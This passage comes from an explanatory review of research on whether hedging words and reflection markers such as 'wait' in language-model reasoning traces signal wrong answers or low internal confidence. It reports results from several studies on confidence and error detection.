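| Ministral 3 8B | 0.820 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.665 | 0.552 | 0.495 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.694 | 0.537 | 0.560 |

The classifier was useful on mathematics but close to guessing on most other kinds of question, even though it was trained on answers to the same kind of question it was tested on. Xiong and colleagues suggest that medical and science answers depend more on background knowledge that surface patterns don't reveal. This fits the weak results for the factual questions and the MRI questions. A misremembered fact can read just like a correct one, without the restarts and unfinished steps that a faulty calculation may leave in the text.

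### A ratio of hedges to checks

The best results for counting words come from Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*. They reasoned that a hedge matters less if the model goes on to check the doubtful step, so they counted both:

Hedge-to-verify ratio = h ÷ (v + 1)

Here h is the number of hedges in the trace and v is the number of words or phrases that indicate checking, such as "recheck" or "verifying". The 1 prevents division by zero. A higher score is meant to indicate a less reliable answer. A trace with six hedges and no checks scores 6, and one with six hedges and two checks scores 2. A trace without hedges scores 0 however much checking it contains.

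The word lists differ from model to model. To build them, Pandey and colleagues first asked four language models, five times each, to list words that express uncertainty and words that express checking. They kept the words that came up consistently, then narrowed each group to the ten closest in meaning to the group as a whole. The ten uncertainty words included "possibly", "maybe" and "seems".

Next, they collected 90 traces from each model under test and extracted every phrase of one to three words that appeared in at least nine of them. They used an embedding model, which represents the meaning of text as a list of numbers, to measure whether each phrase was closer to the hedges or to the checking words. The program added a phrase to one of the two lists if it was clearly closer to that list, and discarded the rest. None of this required knowing which answers were right.

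The researchers still had to decide what counted as "clearly", so they inspected the phrases and chose cutoffs for each model. When they scaled all the cutoffs between half and one and a half times their chosen values, the ratio's average AUROC varied by 12.6 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one test, using only the starting words instead of the longer lists cut the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.700.

The test of the ratio covered 5,455 traces from seven models answering three sets of automatically graded questions: graduate-level science, varied reasoning puzzles and a broad ten-option exam. The ratio, which only requires counting words in a single trace, had a mean AUROC of 0.75, with individual results from 0.64 to 0.84. Asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage also averaged 0.75. Semantic entropy, which samples ten answers per question and measures how far they differ in meaning,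 averaged 0.74 and took about ten times as much computation. Combining the ratio with stated confidence raised the average to 0.79.

### What a missing hedge is worth

About a quarter of the traces in *SELFDOUBT* (1,384) contained no hedges. Of these, 1,330 (96.1%) led to right answers.

To judge this figure, we need to know how often the models were right overall. Pandey and colleagues also propose a rule for deciding which answers to accept. The accepted answers were 89.7% right, which they describe as a gain of 9.2 points over accepting everything. Overall accuracy was therefore about 80.5%, and the rest of the table follows from that:

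| | Wrong | Right | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one hedge | 1,010 | 3,061 | 4,071 |
| No hedge | 54 | 1,330 | 1,384 |
| All | 1,064 | 4,391 | 5,455 |

A missing hedge was good evidence of a right answer. About 30% of right traces had no hedge, compared with 5% of wrong ones. The chance of an error was 3.9% for traces without hedges, compared with 19.5% for all traces.

A hedge was poor evidence of a wrong answer. A detector that flagged every trace with a hedge would catch 95% of the errors but also flag 70% of the right traces. The likelihood ratio is only 1.4, and three out of four flags would be false. The word list can therefore be useful for choosing which answers to accept, even though it is nearly useless for finding answers to reject.

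The 96.1% may be too low. Pandey and colleagues reviewed the 54 traces without hedges that the answer key marked as wrong. They blamed 30 on the key or the grading and 16 on ambiguous questions, which left 8 real errors and raised the figure to 99.4%. But one person made these judgments, and nobody reviewed the hedged traces marked as wrong, where faulty keys presumably also caused some of the apparent errors. The original figures therefore compare the two groups more fairly.

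The pooled figures also mix models that hedge at different rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast produced 29% of all the traces but 60% of those without hedges. If these two were also more accurate than the other models, part of the accuracy gap between hedged and unhedged traces comes from differences between models. Those differences can't explain the whole gap, because the ratio also separated right from wrong answers when the researchers scored each model on each test separately.

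Trace length may also explain some of the ratio's performance. The ratio uses the total number of hedges, so a long trace has more chances to contain one, and length alone had a mean AUROC of 0.70. Traces without hedges may often be the short ones that models write for easy questions. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues used the share of hedged sentences, which largely removes the effect of length and may be one reason their results were weaker. Among traces with hedges, the ratio's AUROC was also about 0.70, so some of its overall performance came from the traces without any.

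The rule failed on Gemini 2.5 Flash mainly because it almost never applied. Only 7 of the model's 775 traces had no hedges. The answer key marked 4 of those (57%) as right, and the review attributed the other three to grading. Like the other two commercial models, Gemini provides only a compressed summary of its reasoning, and Pandey and colleagues say its summaries contained too few usable phrases. They had also given Gemini the loosest cutoff for adding phrases to the hedge list, which may explain why nearly every summary contained a phrase counted as a hedge. Their system now ignores the rule for any model with fewer than four unhedged traces in its sample of 90.

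In the traces, hedges were so common that only their absence was informative. In the factual answers studied by Sadi and colleagues, however, hedges were rare, so finding one more than doubled the odds of an error. Finding none hardly changed the odds, because 89% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones had no hedge. Someone who learned from the traces to trust unhedged text and applied that rule to these answers would accept 969 of the 1,169, and about 390 of the accepted answers would be wrong.

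## Poor reasoning, low confidence and hard questions told apart

A hedge in a model's output may accompany a wrong answer, an invalid step, low internal confidence or a hard question. These four often occur together, since hard questions tend to lower a model's confidence and cause more mistakes. But each can occur without the other three, and counting hedges doesn't show which are present.

A wrong answer can come from valid steps. For example, a model asked how many legs three spiders have might write that a spider has six legs, so three spiders have 18. The question is easy, the model may give the same answer every time, and 18 follows from what it wrote. The answer is wrong only because the premise that a spider has six legs is false.

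An invalid step can also lead to a right answer. A model might simplify 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which gives 1/4. That is correct, and the model may be sure of it, but the same step would wrongly turn 16/62 into 1/2. Researchers call this a lucky guess. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) found lucky guesses in 2.7% to 27% of responses, depending on the test and the type of model.

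A model's internal confidence can be low even when its reasoning is sound and the question is easy. A small model might calculate 12 × 12 by adding 12 × 10 and 12 × 2, and correctly get 144, but give other answers in four out of ten repeated attempts.

Finally, a question that is hard for people can be easy for a model. Most people give the wrong answer to the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. But a model that has learned the standard proof can state it correctly and reach the same answer every time.

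A model that hedged honestly would hedge about the multiplication, and it might hedge about the Monty Hall problem because the result surprises people. It would have no reason to hedge about the spiders or the fraction. A detector that treats hedges as a sign of poor reasoning would then flag the two good arguments and pass both the wrong answer and the invalid step.

### Errors the model has not noticed

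The spiders and the fraction suggest a more general argument. A hedge can express doubt about a step only if something in the model's computation differs from what it would have been had the step been correct. If the model makes an error that is not detected in its computation, the computation and the text continue as if the step were correct, so the error does not cause a hedge. These errors are also the ones that most need an outside detector, because the model has no chance to correct them itself.

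A text with an unnoticed error can still contain hedges. A model might hedge on every question about a subject it often gets wrong, and some of those hedges would fall near errors it never noticed. An unnoticed error can also lead to a problem later, such as two results that contradict each other, and the model may express doubt then.

If the argument is right that models miss many of their own errors, many wrong answers should express no doubt. Nyandwi and colleagues had another language model mark whether each output expressed doubt. Among text-only models, the marking model found doubt in 30.8% of wrong outputs and 20.1% of right ones, so more than two thirds of the wrong ones showed none. Even "thinking" models, which developers train to write a long trace before answering, expressed doubt in 49.7% of their wrong outputs, while "instruct" models, which developers train mainly to follow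 instructions, did so in 11.9%.

These figures fit the argument but don't prove it, because a model might detect an error without mentioning it. In *SELFDOUBT*, about 95% of the wrong traces contained a hedge, which looks like a counterexample, but so did about 70% of the right ones. A hedge somewhere in a long trace may also have nothing to do with the step that went wrong. A stricter test would be to plant an error at a known place and check whether the model reacts there.

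Another approach is to check the argument's premise that expressions of doubt depend on the model's internal state. For *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues trained a probe, a small program that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity. They ran it on 522 traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for multiple-choice questions, mostly about general and academic knowledge. In 215 of these traces, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout.

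A second model then marked every step in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. There were 2.0 such steps per 100 in traces where internal confidence stayed high throughout, and 4.5 per 100 in the others. This is good evidence that these steps partly reflect the model's internal uncertainty.

But the link is looser than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes these steps as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses where the model's internal confidence shifted a lot, yet the most confident traces contained them at nearly half the rate of the others. In one trace, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe's confidence in an answer was above 90% from the first step, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The comparison also doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones,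 so it supports the argument's premise but doesn't test its conclusion.

### Holding the question fixed

If hedges mostly reflect how hard a question is, they should be more common in wrong answers overall but help little in identifying which of several attempts at the same question went wrong. In an August 2026 study, Nyandwi and colleagues tested both predictions on 15,282 traces from 15 models answering six tests of logic, mathematics, visual puzzles and academic knowledge. The models were all small, with openly available weights. Eight work only with text, and the other seven also take images.

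GPT-4o judged each trace. It was given the question, the correct answer and the model's full output, and marked which of nine behaviours were present. One was expressing doubt, typically in phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "maybe". The researchers manually checked 120 traces and agreed with 95.1% of GPT-4o's decisions about six of the main behaviours. On this evidence, GPT-4o identified doubt much more reliably than a word list would.

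They then calculated what they call the lift of each behaviour:

Lift = share of answers that are right when the behaviour is present − share that are right when it is absent

A lift of −10 points means that answers with the behaviour are right 10 percentage points less often than answers without it. Like a correlation, lift doesn't show that the behaviour causes anything. These are the results for expressed doubt, with a further set from seven frontier models on graduate-level science questions (small discrepancies are due to rounding):

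| Models | Right, with doubt | Right, without doubt | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 51.4% | 65.3% | −13.9 |
| Vision-language | 44.7% | 60.7% | −16.1 |
| Frontier | 51.5% | 74.6% | −23.2 |

The pooled figures understate the association within each type of model, because thinking models expressed doubt far more often than instruct models but were also more accurate. Among vision-language models, the lift was −30.2 for thinking models and −24.8 for instruct models.

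Differences in difficulty can produce a negative lift even if doubt says nothing about any single attempt. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an easy question and 100 at a hard one. It gets 90% right on the easy question and 30% right on the hard one, whether or not it hedges, but it hedges more on the hard one:

| | Right, with a hedge | Right, without a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 |
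| Hard question | 18 of 60 | 12 of 40 |
| Both together | 36 of 80 (45%) | 84 of 120 (70%) |

The lift is −25 points when the two questions are pooled, but zero on each question separately. Someone who saw only the wording could guess which question the model was answering, but not which attempts had failed.

To remove this effect, the researchers sampled eight traces per question from 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. For every question with some doubtful traces and some without doubt, they subtracted the accuracy of the second group from that of the first. They then averaged these differences, where 0.01 is one percentage point:

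| Model | Average difference | 95% confidence interval | Questions compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, thinking | +0.006 | −0.021 to +0.034 | 222 |
| Text, instruct | −0.094 | −0.168 to −0.028 | 115 |
| Vision, thinking | −0.017 | −0.054 to +0.020 | 145 |
| Vision, instruct | −0.004 | −0.061 to +0.054 | 38 |

When a thinking model attempted the same question repeatedly, the attempts that expressed doubt were about as accurate as the rest. We would expect this if doubt tracked the question's difficulty, which is the same for every attempt. The text-only instruct model was an exception. Its doubtful attempts were right about 9 percentage points less often than its other attempts at the same question, so its hedges carried some information about the attempt itself. Instruct models rarely express doubt, which may make their doubt more informative.

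This evidence comes from one small model family and two mathematics tests, while the lifts of −14 and −16 come from 15 models and six tests. Some of the drop could be due to the different models and tests rather than to holding the question fixed. But a comparison across model sizes also fits the difficulty explanation. On a visual mathematics test, 66.7% of traces from a 2-billion-parameter thinking model expressed doubt, compared with 43.7% from a 32-billion-parameter one, for which the same questions were probably easier.

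However, the lift stayed negative when Nyandwi and colleagues compared only responses of similar complexity. This is limited evidence against the difficulty explanation, because the judge rated the complexity of the response, and a model can write a simple response to a hard question.

Even when the answer was right, doubt was more common in poor reasoning than in sound reasoning. The judge found it in 44.9% of the text-only models' lucky guesses and 15.5% of their soundly reasoned traces. Wrong answers can't explain this gap, since a lucky guess is right by definition. Question difficulty could explain it, because a model is more likely to need luck on a hard question and the comparison did not match traces from the same question.

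By contrast, when the judge found that the text-only thinking model had corrected itself by revising an earlier claim, the model was right 27 percentage points more often than in its other attempts at the same question. Self-correction often begins with "wait" or "actually", but the judge looked for a real revision, not just these words.

The largest lifts were for behaviours that depend on the content of the argument, including "confidence calibration", which the judge marked as present when a model's expressed certainty matched the strength of its reasoning. Text-only models were right 99.6% of the time when it was present and 20.0% when it was absent, a lift of 79.6 points. On the same question, the difference was 31 points for the thinking model and 52 for the instruct model. Confidence words therefore seem to be very informative when a model uses them well.

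However, the judge knew the correct answer, which may have inflated the result. By the study's definition, a model that reasons weakly and says so is well calibrated, even if its answer is wrong. The judge found expressed doubt in 30.8% of wrong traces but calibrated confidence in only 0.6%. The judge may have been reluctant to credit traces it knew had ended in wrong answers. That seems more likely than nearly all of the doubt being too weak or in the wrong place.

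The judge found calibrated confidence in only 3.4% of lucky guesses, so it was not simply copying the answer key. But it also had the key when it decided which answers were lucky guesses. Repeating the study with a judge that had no answer key would show how much of the lift is real. Even if all of the lift is real, counting words could not reproduce it, because the judge had to assess the reasoning before rating whether the confidence matched.

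### Whether a detector reads the reasoning

A program can score well on a test of arguments without following them. Niven and Kao (2019) documented a clear case in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, using BERT, an early language model. The test gave BERT a claim, a reason and two assumptions, and BERT had to choose the one that made the reason support the claim. For example, "People can choose not to use Google" supports the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly if other search engines don't redirect to Google, but not if they all do.

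BERT's best run scored 77%, just below the 80% average of untrained people. But BERT could reach 71% when given only the two assumptions to choose between, without the claim or the reason, so there was no argument to follow. Words such as "not" were clues to the answer. In 64% of the questions, only one of the two assumptions contained "not", and that assumption was correct 61% of the time. Other common words and word pairs also helped.

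Niven and Kao then added a mirror image of each question, with the claim negated and the correct choice reversed. Every word now appeared equally often in right and wrong assumptions, and BERT's best score fell to 53%, where guessing gives 50%. This shows that a high score on an argument test can come entirely from word patterns, and that a test needs a control to rule this out. BERT is long obsolete, so the result doesn't show how well current models understand arguments.

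*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, May 2026) applies a similar idea to detectors that use reasoning traces to predict wrong answers. Such detectors might rely on the reasoning or on the final answer at the end of the trace. Suppose a trace contains a bad argument that 91 is prime and ends with "Final Answer: prime". The first test, FORCE, replaces the last line with the correct answer, "not prime", in a standard format. The second, REMOVE, deletes the last line. Neither changes the bad argument, and the response still counts as wrong, so a detector that relies on the reasoning should do about as well as before.

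Many detectors did badly. The simplest one, which measures how often ten sampled answers match, was bound to score an AUROC of 0.50 under FORCE, the same as guessing, because FORCE makes all the answers match. RACE's failure was more surprising, because it was designed to compare reasoning paths. On graduate-level science questions answered by Gemma 3 27B, its AUROC was 0.59 under REMOVE but 0.24 under FORCE, which means that under FORCE it usually ranked right responses as more suspicious than wrong ones.

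The researchers also built a detector, TRACT, which uses eleven features of the wording and layout of ten traces per question. They think bad reasoning wanders where good reasoning would settle. TRACT measures, for example, how often questions appear in the traces, how irregular the step lengths become and how much vocabulary the traces share.

One feature TRACT uses is the trend in hedging. It counts the hedges in each step of a trace and fits a straight line to the counts. A rising line counts as a sign of error. A four-step trace with 0, 0, 1 and 2 hedges has the same total as one with 2, 1, 0 and 0, but the line rises for the first and falls for the second. The word list includes "maybe", "might" and "hmm", but also "however" and "although", which mark a contrast and need not express doubt.

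Across five models and four tests, TRACT's AUROC averaged 0.67 under FORCE and 0.68 under REMOVE, while the best of the seven other detectors averaged 0.57 under FORCE. TRACT's individual results ranged from 0.45 to 0.84. Simple features of the wording can therefore help detect errors even when the final answer does not.

Before measuring anything, TRACT deletes the lines that state the answer, so its stability under the two tests is less impressive than its average score. The results also don't show that rising hedge density would hold up on its own, because Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the features only in blocks, and the block with the hedging trend also contains four measures of length and layout. That block was the strongest of the three on a test of causal reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.66.

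On mathematics, the strongest block mainly measures shared vocabulary, and it scored 0.80 by itself. If ten attempts differ from one another in wording at the middle and end of their reasoning, the model probably hasn't settled on one solution, so this block comes close to measuring internal confidence.

TRACT also gives one score to all ten traces for a question, so it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one. It may be detecting questions that are hard for the model, as expressed doubt seemed to do in the Qwen3 traces. The labels don't rule this out, because they record whether an answer was wrong, not whether a step was invalid. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe FORCE and REMOVE as necessary checks that can't prove a detector verifies the logic.

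### "Wait" before and after the answer has settled

A model can use a reflection marker such as "Wait, but" either to try an alternative while it is undecided or to double-check an answer it has already settled on. *Oops, Wait* measured how likely models were to begin a new paragraph with particular words. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, the average probability of "wait" was 15.4% in right traces and 25.8% in wrong ones. The probability of "but" was 3.7% in right traces and 7.2% in wrong ones, and that of "alternatively" was 3.7% and 9.0%. The comparison didn't control for differences between the questions.

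The researchers cut reasoning traces short at successive points and asked the model for its answer each time, to find where it settled on one. In traces that ended correctly, the probability of the right answer usually jumped at one point instead of rising gradually.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located this jump in three other models. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer at that point, and recorded its confidence in the answer. They call the sentence with the largest gain in confidence the commitment boundary. Its position depended mostly on the model. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. In gpt-oss-20b's traces, sentences after the boundary still often began with hedges, and some explicitly challenged or rechecked the answer.

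To test whether those later sentences affected the answer, the researchers changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, and in 61% when they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers there. When they changed half of the numbers instead, it kept its answer in 72% and 27% of runs, respectively. The later text therefore influenced the answer, but less than the earlier text did.

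The researchers caution that it may have uses their method can't detect, such as adjusting the model's confidence. They also left out questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so the results may not apply to very easy questions.

Boppana and colleagues found no consistent pattern in where markers appear relative to shifts in confidence, so a marker's position doesn't reliably tell the two uses apart. When DeepSeek-R1 answered general-knowledge questions, it was twice as likely to reconsider something in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. This pattern disappeared on graduate-level science questions. GPT-OSS 120B tended to reconsider before the shifts instead. The results also changed a good deal when the researchers used a different window or threshold for a shift.

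*First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after first proposing an answer to a mathematics problem, and found that over 90% of their reflections kept that answer, whether it was right or wrong. The models also reflected more on easier problems than on harder ones. This seems to be the opposite of the pattern in the Qwen3 study, where expressions of doubt were more common on harder problems. A detector that adds hedges and reflection markers together may therefore combine two signals that partly cancel out.

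## Whether a marker keeps its meaning across tasks, models and training stages

A model could use hedges differently from people and still use them consistently. Suppose it writes "perhaps" only when its confidence is very high and "probably" only when its confidence is low. People would misread both words, but a program that had learned this pattern could still infer the model's confidence from them. This works only if each word goes with about the same level of confidence wherever the model uses it.

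Liu and Cohan's *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests its title question on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets ranging from obscure trivia to science exams.

### How much confidence goes with a word

Liu and Cohan first estimated how confident a model was in each sentence it wrote. They had it answer the same question 20 more times, and a second model scored each new response 1 if it agreed with the sentence, 0 if it contradicted the sentence and 0.5 if it did neither. The average of the 20 scores is the model's internal confidence in that sentence.

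They then averaged these figures over all the sentences in which a model used a given marker on a given dataset:

Marker internal confidence = sum of the internal confidence of the sentences containing the marker ÷ number of those sentences

Suppose a model writes "perhaps" in three sentences on a history test. For the first sentence, 18 of the 20 new responses agree and 2 contradict it, so the internal confidence is 0.90. For the second, 12 agree, 4 contradict it and 4 do neither, which gives 0.70. For the third, 10 agree and 10 contradict it, which gives 0.50. The marker internal confidence of "perhaps" is the average of the three, 0.70. None of these figures depends on whether the sentences are true.

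A program could now treat every new "perhaps" as a confidence of 0.70. If the model then uses the word in two sentences where its internal confidence is 0.80 and 0.55, the program is off by 0.10 and 0.15, an average error of 0.125. Liu and Cohan calculated this average error for each model, first with new questions from the same dataset and then with questions from other datasets.

All 13 models had a larger average error across datasets than within a dataset. The increase was largest for GPT-5, from 0.11 to 0.26, and smallest for Qwen3-32B, from 0.11 to 0.13.

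Even for Qwen3-32B, the value of a word could change a great deal between two particular datasets. The table gives its marker internal confidence on SimpleQA (short factual questions chosen to be hard), HaluEval (spotting false statements) and SciQ (science exam questions):

| Marker | SimpleQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
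| might | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

The model was more confident when it wrote "possibly" about science than when it wrote "probably" about hard trivia. A program would have to identify the type of question before it could interpret either word.

The values seem to depend partly on how hard the questions are. In seven of the 13 models, a marker's value on a dataset correlated at more than 0.6 with the model's accuracy there, though for Gemini 3.1 Pro the correlation was only 0.07. The link to difficulty fits Nyandwi and colleagues' finding that expressed doubt mostly tracked how hard the question was.

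### Why the markers are hard to tell apart

Within a single dataset, a model's markers tended to have similar values. On SciQ, six of Qwen3-32B's hedges had values between 0.86 and 0.99. "Presumably" had the highest value, which matched that of sentences with no hedge.

Liu and Cohan measured this spread with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the marker values divided by their average. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 across the models and was 0.16 for GPT-5. The models' internal confidence in individual sentences generally ran from 0 to 1, so they did have different levels of confidence to express.

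The narrow range also makes the small errors within a dataset less impressive. If a model is about 90% confident in most of its sentences, a program that ignores the words and always guesses 0.90 will have a small error too. GPT-5's error of 0.11 is about as large as the difference between "possibly" and "probably" in Qwen3-32B's answers on SciQ.

In larger models, however, the marker values formed several distinct clusters, so these models may use hedges to distinguish a few broad levels of confidence, even if "likely" and "probably" are interchangeable.

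A word's average confidence can also hide large differences between its uses. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that a particular person was born in Belgrade, but its internal confidence in that sentence was 1.00, compared with an average of 0.35 for "uncertain" on the same dataset. Reflection markers also vary in meaning. *Smart Picks in the Dark* points out that "alternatively" can introduce an equivalent derivation instead of a doubt about the first one.

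Liu and Cohan told the models in their study to express uncertainty by hedging, with at most one marker per sentence, and discarded any sentence that had more. When they removed the limit for three models, the average stayed close to one marker per hedged sentence, so the limit probably made little difference. The instruction to hedge may matter more, because the models were not hedging spontaneously. Liu and Cohan also turned off extended reasoning wherever they could, so the results apply to short answers, not to reasoning traces.

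### Ranking the markers

A program could work without a fixed value for each word if the words kept the same order of confidence. For example, if "probably" always goes with more confidence than "might", that order is useful even when both values change.

The researchers ranked each model's markers by value on every dataset and compared the rankings using a rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means two datasets give the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Qwen3-32B averaged 0.88 and GPT-5 averaged 0.83, which seems to be strong evidence that a model's markers keep a similar order across datasets.

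However, the researchers had counted "no hedge" as a marker. When they left it out, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models, for example from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5 and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash. It barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B and rose from 0.68 to 0.80 for Llama 3.3 70B.

A single entry can change a rank correlation substantially. Suppose a model's hedges rank "probably", "might", "possibly" from most to least confident on one dataset, and "possibly", "probably", "might" on another. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.5. If unhedged sentences rank first on both datasets, including them raises the correlation to 0.4, although the order of the hedges is as unstable as before.

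For most of these models, the stable part of the ranking was largely the difference between hedging and not hedging. That difference can still be useful, since in *SELFDOUBT* the absence of any hedge was good evidence that an answer was right. But a program that assigns separate weights to "might", "possibly" and "probably" relies on an order that was not stable for most of the models.

### Accuracy instead of internal confidence

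Users often care more about whether an answer is right than about how confident the model was. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) examines whether markers keep a stable relationship with accuracy. It defines a marker's confidence as the share of answers containing it that are right. If a model writes "fairly certain" in 100 answers and 80 of them are right, the phrase has a confidence of 80% for that model on that dataset.

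These values come from tests of seven models on seven datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and law. The models were older, such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, and were instructed to use exactly one marker in each answer.

The values differed from the actual accuracy by an average of 8.2 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and 17.7 points on questions from other datasets. Asking the models to give their confidence as a number produced an error of 16.6 points, so decoding the words was more accurate on the familiar dataset and slightly less accurate on the others.

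The comparison on familiar datasets favors the words, because the researchers fitted the words' values to each dataset but used the models' numbers unchanged. A program could also get a small calibration error without reading the words, by assigning every answer the model's average accuracy on that dataset, but its estimates wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The ranking of markers was unstable across datasets here too, with an average rank correlation of 0.21 and only 0.37 for the best model. As in Liu and Cohan's study, marker values rose and fell with the model's accuracy on the dataset.

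Liu, Zong and colleagues also criticize the models because almost no marker appeared in answers that were right less than 10% of the time. That standard seems too demanding. The questions were yes/no or multiple-choice with at most five options, so even random guessing would be right at least 20% of the time.

More accurate models had steadier marker values, with a correlation of −0.88 between accuracy and variation across datasets. This gives some reason to expect markers to become steadier as models become more accurate, although seven models are a small sample. In Liu and Cohan's newer study, larger Qwen3 models mostly had smaller errors across datasets, but GPT-5 had a larger error (0.26) than the smaller GPT-5 Mini (0.19).

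### The same word from different models

A program that has learned how one model uses hedges can badly misjudge another model's confidence. On SciQ, Qwen3-32B's internal confidence averaged 0.96 when it wrote "likely", while GPT-5's averaged 0.74 when it used no hedge. GPT-5's average was higher, at 0.81, when it wrote "most likely". Its unhedged statements may have scored lower because they contained more details that other responses could contradict.

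Models agree more when researchers ask them what markers mean. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) had models convert markers into probabilities. Different models put the markers in a similar order but assigned them different probabilities, and the researchers warn that a single conversion table would hide these differences. But a model may rank "probably" above "might" when asked about them and still not follow that order in its own answers.

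*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer particular questions, yes or no. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were harder, and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they answered no. A "yes" therefore implied an easier question when it came from a model that answered no more readily. If models choose hedges in the same way, "probably" will cover different ranges of difficulty in different models.

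Moran and Whiting also found that a model's answers predicted another model's performance about as well as its own. This is further evidence that expressed confidence mostly reflects a question's apparent difficulty for models in general.

### Planting an error to test "wait"

A marker's meaning can also change while a single model is in training. *Inherited, Not Invented* (October 2026) measures this by comparing how the model continues the opening steps of a correct solution to a mathematics problem with how it continues the same steps with one arithmetic error added. The researchers recorded whether "wait" appeared in the first two sentences of each continuation.

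For example, one version might end with "7 times 13 is 91" and the other with "7 times 13 is 81". If the model writes "wait", that counts as a hit after the second version and a false alarm after the first. Both versions come from the same problem, so its difficulty can't explain a difference in how often the model writes "wait" after each.

The researchers ran the test on OLMo-3, a model whose developers have released copies saved at different points in training. One series of copies, OLMo-3 RL-Zero, comes from reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. These are the results for "wait" at the start and end of that training:

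| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Response criterion (c) | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Both rates rose, which could mean that the model had become better at noticing errors, or only that it wrote "wait" more readily. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each step produces some amount of evidence of an error, and that the model writes "wait" when this evidence passes a cutoff. It also assumes that the amount of evidence follows one bell curve for correct steps and another of equal width for wrong steps.

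Sensitivity is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them. A positive criterion means that the model needs more evidence than the midpoint before it writes "wait", and a negative one means that it needs less. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

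c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. At the start of training, the hit rate of 47.1% becomes −0.07 and the false-alarm rate of 19.9% becomes −0.85. Sensitivity is −0.07 + 0.85, or about 0.77 when calculated from the unrounded positions, and the criterion is half of 0.07 + 0.85, or 0.46. At the end, the positions are 0.63 and −0.66, so sensitivity is 1.29 and the criterion is about 0.01.

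Both explanations were therefore partly right. The model wrote "wait" more readily, and it also got better at telling the planted errors from correct steps. If its sensitivity had stayed at 0.77 while the false-alarm rate rose to 25.4%, the hit rate would have been about 54% instead of 73.7%.

This is good evidence that "wait" can carry information about errors. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that training would weaken the link, but it became stronger. The absence of "wait" also became more informative, lowering the odds of an error by about a third at the start of training and by almost two thirds at the end.

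The results also show why "wait" is a poor detector of errors by itself. If one step in 20 contained an error, about 11% of the steps followed by "wait" would be wrong at the start of training and about 13% at the end, when roughly seven in eight would still be false alarms.

When the model solved the same problem at three points in training, it wrote "wait" 10, then 16, then 36 times. The way it used the word also changed. The first solution contains "Wait, is that correct?", while the last contains "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which restates a value that was already right.

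The change was much smaller when reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning in the same model family. Measured with a longer list of reflection markers, including "hmm" and "actually", sensitivity rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in a 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in a 32-billion-parameter one. On the RL-Zero series, the longer list was less sensitive than "wait" alone (1.09 against 1.29 at the end).

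The test covers only arithmetic errors in English mathematics problems, and each series of copies comes from a single training run. A planted error may also be easier to notice than one the model makes by itself.

Training stage seems to affect hedges. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. On multiple-choice questions, tuning improved the calibration of the confidence that models expressed in words and numbers, but worsened the calibration of estimates based on token probabilities. This presumably also changed how a model's words relate to its internal confidence, so a table built before tuning to translate hedges into confidence levels might not work afterwards.

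### Moving a threshold to a new task or model

A rule that works on one task or model may fail on another. Someone who tested Qwen3-32B on science questions might decide to trust any sentence with "likely", because the model's internal confidence in those sentences averaged 0.96. On hard trivia, the same rule would accept sentences whose internal confidence averaged 0.57. A rule that flags every step followed by "wait" would keep false alarms just under 20% on the OLMo-3 base model, but not after reinforcement learning.

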